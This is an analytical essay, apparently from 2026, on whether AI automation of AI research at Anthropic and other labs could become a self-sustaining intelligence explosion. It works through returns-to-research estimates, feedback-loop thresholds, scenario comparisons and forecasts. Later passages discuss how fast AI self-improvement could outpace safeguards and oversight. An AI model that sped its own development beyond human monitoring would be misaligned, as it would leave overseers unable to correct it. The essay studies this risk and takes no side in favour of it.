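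Training aimed at benchmarks could also raise scores without making models equally better at other work. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. Companies can train models intensively on such tasks through reinforcement learning, because software can score the results. The falling loss is some reassurance, since training for a benchmark can't by itself make a model better at predicting unseen text. But it doesn't show that the gains in coding extend to research that is hard to score.

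The timing of the acceleration is also hard to reconcile with METR's figure of 80%. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that AI had raised researchers' productivity at Anthropic only about 1.6-fold, which Todd calculated would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year. If those estimates were about right in the spring, AI labour can't have caused most of the acceleration in its first six months. METR's figure could then be right only if the early causes faded at about the same time as AI took over, so that the pace stayed roughly the same.

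That is possible, since one-off gains fade and agents improved a great deal between spring and autumn. METR may also have seen direct evidence in the material Anthropic redacted. But the public data would look much the same if the early causes were still contributing and AI's share were closer to a third than four-fifths.

More time would normally help to tell these explanations apart, because gains from catching up or from one large model should run out, while gains from improving agents should grow. But on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. That makes the comparison harder, because the delay could explain a slower rise in Anthropic's scores in early 2027.

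## Is the feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating by itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, progress could still slow down again. The company has kept adding people and chips, and a feedback loop that relies on these additions would weaken if they stopped. Whether AI could sustain the acceleration alone depends partly on returns to research (r), the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

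### What research effort has returned so far

The most detailed estimate of r for software comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency rose by about 55% a year and the number of tests by about 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but that shortcut works only while progress is steady. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements, they got an r of 0.83.

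At that value, 23% more testing each year supports only about 19% more efficiency each year in the long run. Much of the 55% therefore probably came from gains that couldn't last, such as a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network.

AI has no record this detailed. For most other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They began with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and used the data to narrow that range. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill used the same method for language models, measuring effort by the number of papers.

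| Type of software | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

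Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the ranges for language models and SAT solvers exclude values below 1. An average rate of progress doesn't show whether progress was slowing, and for this reason the simple ratio for chess was almost three times too high. If the estimate for language models were too high by a similar factor, r would be well below 1.

Counting papers about language also misses some of the research that improved language models, because the models use techniques from computer vision. If the missing research grew more slowly, as academic research probably did, the true r is higher than the estimate.

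Tadepalli looks instead at the cost of running a model, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. Tadepalli pools four estimates and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of AI companies grows 2.4-fold. By these figures, one doubling of research yields about 1.07 doublings of the automated workforce, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

In Tadepalli's model, research must also more than double the limit that human tasks place on it. This condition looks easier to meet, with an estimate of 3.45 doublings, but the estimate assumes that agents take over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of task they can complete doubles. At that rate, the human share should have fallen by about two-thirds between March and August 2026. By Anthropic's count, it fell by only a quarter, from 99% to 74%. Anthropic counts only work that agents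 did with high-level supervision, so the two measures differ, but the slower rate would reduce the estimate to about 1 doubling.

Both of Tadepalli's conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew from the range of published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how quickly efficiency is growing. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

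### Why growing compute confuses the estimates

While researchers were making this progress, AI companies were adding chips even faster than people. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that allows for this. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. If we counted only the staff, r would be ln 3 ÷ ln 2.3, or about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill guess that two-thirds of research spending went on compute. Weighting the two inputs by spending gives

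r = ln 3 ÷ (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3) ≈ 0.95

This estimate still applies to a company that keeps adding chips. If the number of chips stops growing, only labour, which makes up a third of research effort, can increase, so doubling the labour yields a third as many doublings of efficiency, or about 0.32. The same correction reduces the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and Ho and Whitfill find that it brings all their estimates below 1.

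The correction that lowers r from 0.95 to 0.32 assumes that an experiment always needs the same amount of computing power. If better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments at the same rate as it does for agents, as Forethought suggests it could, r stays at 0.95.

Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r can also credit software with gains that were only possible because more chips allowed larger training runs. If half the doublings of efficiency depended on larger runs, an r of 0.95 would fall to just under 0.5 once the runs stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out post-training and treat a smarter model as if it were a larger number of researchers. Both choices could make the estimates too low.

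More years of data wouldn't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues looked at 66 years of US data, in which productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that they couldn't rule out research having no effect on productivity. AI has a much shorter record, and compute has grown alongside everything else. An r of about 1 is a reasonable middle estimate, but 0.5 or 2 would also fit much of the evidence.

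### Following one improvement around the loop

Two METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. The paper traces an improvement all the way around the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

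returns to research × effort response × capability response > 1

The effort response is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%. The capability response is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Multiplying all three gives the strength of the loop, which is how many further doublings of efficiency one doubling leads to.

Cunningham and colleagues set returns to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They leave out the compute used to run agents, which was probably a small part of research spending when the efficiency data were collected.

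They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where each extra point multiplies capability by the same amount. They estimate a capability response of about 6.5 from how ECI scores rise with training compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

Nobody has measured the effort response, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would need to be for the loop to keep accelerating by itself. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, it must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

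This threshold follows from how quickly ideas get harder to find. When r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which roughly double research effort if each point raises it by about 15%. At only 9% per point, effort rises by less than half, and the next doubling of efficiency takes longer.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is in fact 9%. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the strength of the loop is

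1 × (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

A loop of this strength can't sustain an acceleration, but it would eventually make the progress from adding people and chips about 2.3 times as large, using the same arithmetic as Davidson's speed-up calculator.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and fairly small changes to it would move the loop's strength to the other side of 1.

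| Assumption | Returns to research | Rise in effort over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 1 | 4-fold | 0.56 |
| Labour is only half of research effort | 1 | 2-fold | 0.28 |
| Ho and Whitfill's r for language models | 1.89 | 4-fold | 1.06 |
| Uplift is 12-fold | 1 | 12-fold | 1.01 |
| Uplift is 12-fold, labour is half of effort | 1 | 3.5-fold | 0.50 |

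The fourfold figure almost certainly overstates the loop's strength. Staff probably overestimated their own gains, and the uplift applies only to human labour, while research also needs chips for experiments. If labour is half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the total, a gain of about 4% per point.

Even if all of the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff now report counted as extra research effort, it would pass the threshold of 15% a point only if they had gained it over about 16 points or fewer. They probably gained it over many more, because the figure comes from newer models. At the rates METR measured, Anthropic's own version of the index rose by almost 40 points between February 2025 and October 2026. A 12-fold gain over 40 points is only about 6% a point, roughly the same as the fourfold gain reported in spring, which was spread over about 25 points. The two indexes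 have different scales, so the 15% threshold doesn't apply exactly, but the higher uplift doesn't clearly show that each point has become more valuable.

The average gain per point can also be lower than the recent gain. Suppose the first ten of the 16 points raised researchers' output by only half, and the last six raised it from 1.5 times its original level to four times. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, enough to pass the threshold. A pattern like this is plausible because early agents helped very little. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

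Another way to estimate the effort response is to compare a better model with extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from earlier research that one ECI point raises agents' productivity about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute would. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes on agents. At 30%, the company has to spend at least half its budget on agents to reach the threshold, while at 15% it would fall just short even if it spent the whole budget on them. The underlying studies are old and used different tasks, but this method doesn't rely on people's guesses about their own productivity.

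The calculation also leaves out a second loop, in which models that need less compute let the same chips run more agents. The main loop has a strength of 0.56, so the second would have to add 0.44 to reach the total of 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because agents on the NanoGPT speedrun soon stopped finding many improvements, however much more METR spent on them.

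### How an acceleration can run out

A loop can pass the threshold and still stop well before an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce "growth spurts". They expect the largest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, rather than in designing new models, where results are much harder to check.

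Suppose training has two necessary parts, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. The compute each part needs is the inverse of its efficiency, and the total is the sum of the two:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

At first, each part needs 50 units of compute. AI can improve only the second part. If it could improve both equally, the loop would have a strength of 4.

| Doublings of A₂ | Compute for the second part | Total compute | Overall efficiency | Strength of the loop |
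|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.78 | 0.44 |

The loop starts at half its full strength, because a 1% improvement in the second part improves overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the second part's efficiency has doubled twice, that part uses only a fifth of the compute, so a 1% improvement in it raises overall efficiency by just 0.2%, and the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Growth in overall efficiency slows sooner than progress on the second part does, and overall efficiency can never exceed twice its starting level unless somebody improves the first part.

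Someone who measured the loop at the beginning would find a strength of 2 and might predict an explosion. The same could happen at Anthropic if agents are quickly improving the parts of its research that are easiest to check. AI could then start a new spurt by learning to improve a part that had been holding progress back. From outside, a series of spurts might look like fast, steady progress, even if none of them lasted.

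Some parts may also reach a limit, such as code that already uses much of a chip's capacity, but researchers have improved some other algorithms by factors of a thousand or more. How long a spurt lasts therefore depends on which parts AI can improve and how well it can improve them.

### Faster AI research without a faster economy

AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to sustain itself.

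For example, suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 4.5 points of broad capability, the second adds 3 and the third adds 2, because jobs other than AI research require data that better algorithms can't supply. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, but broad capability improves more and more slowly, by 0.38 points a month during the first doubling, 0.31 during the second and 0.26 during the third.

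Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably also include mathematics and most programming, because software can check the results there too. These fields are valuable in themselves, so even a narrow acceleration would matter. Progress could spread further if AI found an algorithm that learned new jobs from very little data.

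Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The small effect so far may partly reflect slow adoption rather than weak models.

If models became much better at AI research but only slightly better at customers' work, the financial feedback loop would be weaker, because companies might have trouble paying for the chips they need for more research.

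Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to score, so the ECI may rise quickly even if broad capability doesn't. The 15% threshold uses the ECI, so passing it would be better evidence that AI research has sped up than that the economy is about to be transformed.

### What AI companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues list figures and experiments that companies could share, each of which would help measure one part of the loop.

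| Data or experiment | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so returns to research |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of research effort, and so returns to research |
| Spending on experiments, by area and over time | Returns to research, and how far chips limit agents |
| Spending on inference for research | Returns to research and the effort response |
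| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, by a separate method |
| Teams with random amounts of labour and compute | How quickly the effort response falls when chips are short |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | The effort response |
| Agents' results on real training problems at different budgets | The effort response |
| Efficiency gains in training runs of several sizes | The capability response |
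| Revenue, spending on data and the cost of raising money | The wider loops through money and data |

Spending on inference for research may be the most useful single figure, because it helps measure both returns to research and the effort response. A company could publish it as a share of its research budget without revealing technical methods. A randomised trial would cost more but could measure the effort response directly. The company would give some researchers the newest model and others the previous one, then compare the value of their work.

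Tadepalli's results suggest giving priority instead to measuring the growth rate of efficiency. In those simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. But Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so we can't use the simulations to judge how valuable it would be to measure that bottleneck.

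Efficiency figures are also among the hardest for companies to share, and Anthropic removed its own from METR's public assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures to officials and outside auditors. Auditors could then check whether the feedback loop was getting stronger without revealing the figures to rival companies.

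## How much progress each scenario would bring

We can compare a steady speed-up with an intelligence explosion by counting years of progress at the pace before AI contributed much to research. With Davidson's estimate of a 2.1-fold speed-up in total progress, five calendar years would bring 10.5 years of progress, 5.5 more than without the speed-up. An explosion that fits ten years of progress into one, for example, would add nine years.

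An explosion may never happen, so we multiply its gain by its probability, p. The expected gains over five years are equal when

p × (N − 1) = 5 × (steady speed-up − 1)

A steady speed-up of 2.1 adds 5.5 years of progress. An explosion that compresses ten years of progress into one adds nine, so it needs a probability of 5.5 ÷ 9, or 61%, to match the steady gain in expectation. One that compresses 30 years needs only 19%. Explosions that compress three or five years add only two or four, so they couldn't match the steady gain even if they were certain.

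| Years packed into one (N) | Years gained | Chance needed to match 1.4 | Chance needed to match 2.1 | Chance needed to match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% | None is enough | None is enough |
| 5 | 4 | 50% | None is enough | None is enough |
| 10 | 9 | 22% | 61% | None is enough |
| 30 | 29 | 7% | 19% | 34% |

The result depends heavily on the size of the steady speed-up. A speed-up of 1.4 times, METR's figure for models from all developers, adds only two years of progress over five years. A 22% chance of a ten-year explosion would add as much in expectation. A threefold speed-up adds ten years over the same period, more than a ten-year explosion would add even if it were certain.

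Davidson and Houlden guess at a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. If explosions between three and ten years average five, and larger ones average 20, the expected gain is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 19, or 5.4 years, almost the same as the 5.5 years in the steady scenario. It falls to 3.8 years if the larger ones average 12, and rises to 7.4 if they average 30. The comparison therefore depends on the size of the largest explosions, which we know least about. Both estimates assume that AI already does all the research. Partial automation can speed up progress before then, which favours the steady case.

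### When one scenario leads to the other

An explosion would grow out of steady automation, so a company could go through both. If it worked at 2.1 times the old pace for four years and then made ten years of progress in the fifth, it would make what used to be 18.4 years of progress in total. The explosion would then add 7.9 years of progress instead of nine, because steady automation alone would already have brought 2.1 years of progress in that fifth year.

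A scenario that ends with more progress can still be behind for most of the period. Suppose progress stays at its old pace for four years, and then ten years' worth happens in the fifth. The total is 14 years of progress, compared with 10.5 for a steady speed-up that begins at once. But the steady speed-up is ahead until about the middle of the fifth year, so people would have better AI until then.

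A steady speed-up may also turn into self-sustaining acceleration if better agents strengthen the feedback loop enough in the third year. This would be hard to predict from a pace of 2.1 measured in the second year.

### How many years could fit into one

Physical limits make the bottom row of the table doubtful. Suppose effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, roughly its recent pace. To fit several years of progress into one on a fixed stock of chips, software alone would have to supply a factor of 12 for each of those years. Three years would take a 1,700-fold improvement, five years a 250,000-fold one, ten years about 60 billion-fold, and 30 years a factor with 33 digits.

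Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in under a year. On this scale, that gain equals about 4.6 years of progress. A 20% chance of more than ten years of progress looks high by comparison. However, Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how much progress is possible before software reaches its limits, and better chips could raise the total.

Reaching ten times the old pace is also easier than packing ten years into one. Chan and colleagues calculate how soon the pace would rise tenfold after full automation if returns to research stayed at the average of three published estimates and nothing else held research back. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take

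4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. But nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so 17 months have brought less than three and a half years of software progress. A steady 3.3-fold speed-up in software, the figure behind Davidson's 2.1, would have brought 56 months' worth in the same time.

The explosion would overtake the steady speed-up soon afterwards, because the same formula gives infinitely many doublings before the 19th month. Chan and colleagues reject that result because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. How much progress the explosion brings therefore depends almost entirely on what happens after the formula stops being realistic.

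### Who expects an acceleration, and when

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other subjects. Respondents estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

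Such an acceleration would add four years of progress over two years, whereas a steady 2.1-fold speed-up would add 2.2. To finish in time, it would have to begin by the start of 2027. The target is easier to reach than it sounds because it is measured against progress from 2018 to 2024. If the pace of effective compute growth doubled in 2024, as the pace of improvement in Epoch Capabilities Index scores did, a further 1.5-fold speed-up would be enough.

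Survey participants also said what evidence would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, while experts would barely change theirs. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These medians are rough because there were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

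Later forecasts mostly concern full automation. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a 30% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2027, and at least a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Clark expects a demonstration on a smaller model first, because leading models are expensive and need the work of many people. AI hasn't yet shown enough creativity for Clark to expect full automation sooner. If it hasn't been achieved by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix. Clark repeated the forecast to Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

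OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can set its own research questions (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI says it met its previous goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, on schedule in September 2026, though it was judging its own product.

Full automation would lead to an explosion only if returns to research are high enough, so we can't infer from either date when an explosion would begin. If we accept Clark's 60% and Davidson and Houlden's 20%, there is about a 12% chance that full automation will arrive by the end of 2028 and lead to an explosion of more than ten years' progress.

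### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

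In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

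In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also underrated small gains at low benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some of the forecasting misses are less dramatic than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected a top score of 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three in total.

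Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, for example, and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the expected date of fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because the group expected less speed-up from AI before that point. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Many readers thought the group's scenario *AI 2027* was extreme, but events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The group has also lowered the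 chance it gives to very fast takeoffs, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software.

This record mostly concerns how capable AI would become, not whether AI would speed up its own development. Forecasters could have underestimated progress simply because they didn't trust the existing trend. Still, superforecasters' poor results elsewhere are a reason to give their 8% less weight than the experts' 20%. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert forecast.

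### Less time to react

One very fast year can add as much to the expected gain as several moderately fast ones, but it gives people less time to respond. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to design, test and put in place. At the old pace, AI advances by half a year's worth in that time. With a steady speed-up of 2.1, it advances by about one year's worth, and in an explosion that brings ten years of progress in one year, it advances by five. The safeguard may then address the wrong risks by the time it is in place.

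How much this matters varies by field. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, attacks and defences are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. AI could also help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In such fields, faster AI progress can increase the danger even if it helps both sides equally with design.

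Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress to be harder to adjust to. One possible precedent is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s that put many American factory workers out of work. Some economists think it did more harm because it happened so quickly. Laws and democratic procedures could also fall behind, and political leaders could use a temporary increase in their power to take control of institutions.

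Errors in AI systems could also build up. Clark gives the example of a method for keeping AI safe that is 99.9% accurate each time one system builds the next. Its accuracy falls to 95% after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. The loss depends on the number of generations, so slow progress would eventually have the same problem. But slow progress gives people time to inspect each generation and correct the method.

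Companies could also choose to go more slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers can monitor their systems. He also gives the strongest argument against slowing down, which is that people may need smarter AI to defend themselves against other AI. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support the development of tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Such tools would be more useful if they existed before an intelligence explosion began, because there would be little time to build them once ten years of progress was happening in one year.

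### Why the economy would move more slowly

Experts and superforecasters disagree much more about the effects of an acceleration than about its likelihood. In METR's pilot, both groups estimated the probability of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

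So far the economic evidence has supported the more cautious view. Todd and most other forecasters, including many who badly underestimated AI, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Clark expects Amdahl's law to apply to the economy too, and gives drug trials as an example. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three to find and seven to test and approve, and that AI speeds up only the finding. If that goes 2.1 times as fast, as in the steady speed-up, the drug reaches patients after 8.4 years. If it goes ten times as fast, as in the explosion, the drug takes 7.3 years. The explosion saves only about a year more than the steady speed-up, although AI progress is almost five times as fast. AI could save more time by finding drugs that are less likely to fail, but someone would still have to test them on patients.

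Adoption could be faster than with earlier technologies if new companies don't have to wait for old ones to change. Clark expects companies with many computers and few employees to emerge and increasingly trade with one another. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. Digital businesses like these could grow almost as quickly as AI improved.

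Physical work would still take time. Experts in the same survey expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is about 17% a year, while algorithmic efficiency grows several-fold. Local opposition can slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

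With a steady speed-up, companies can build, regulators can approve and workers can retrain while AI improves. After an explosion, most of that work would remain, and an explosion in narrow capabilities such as mathematics and programming would give many industries little they could use. GDP could therefore be similar in both scenarios for several years, even if the explosion had produced far more capable AI.
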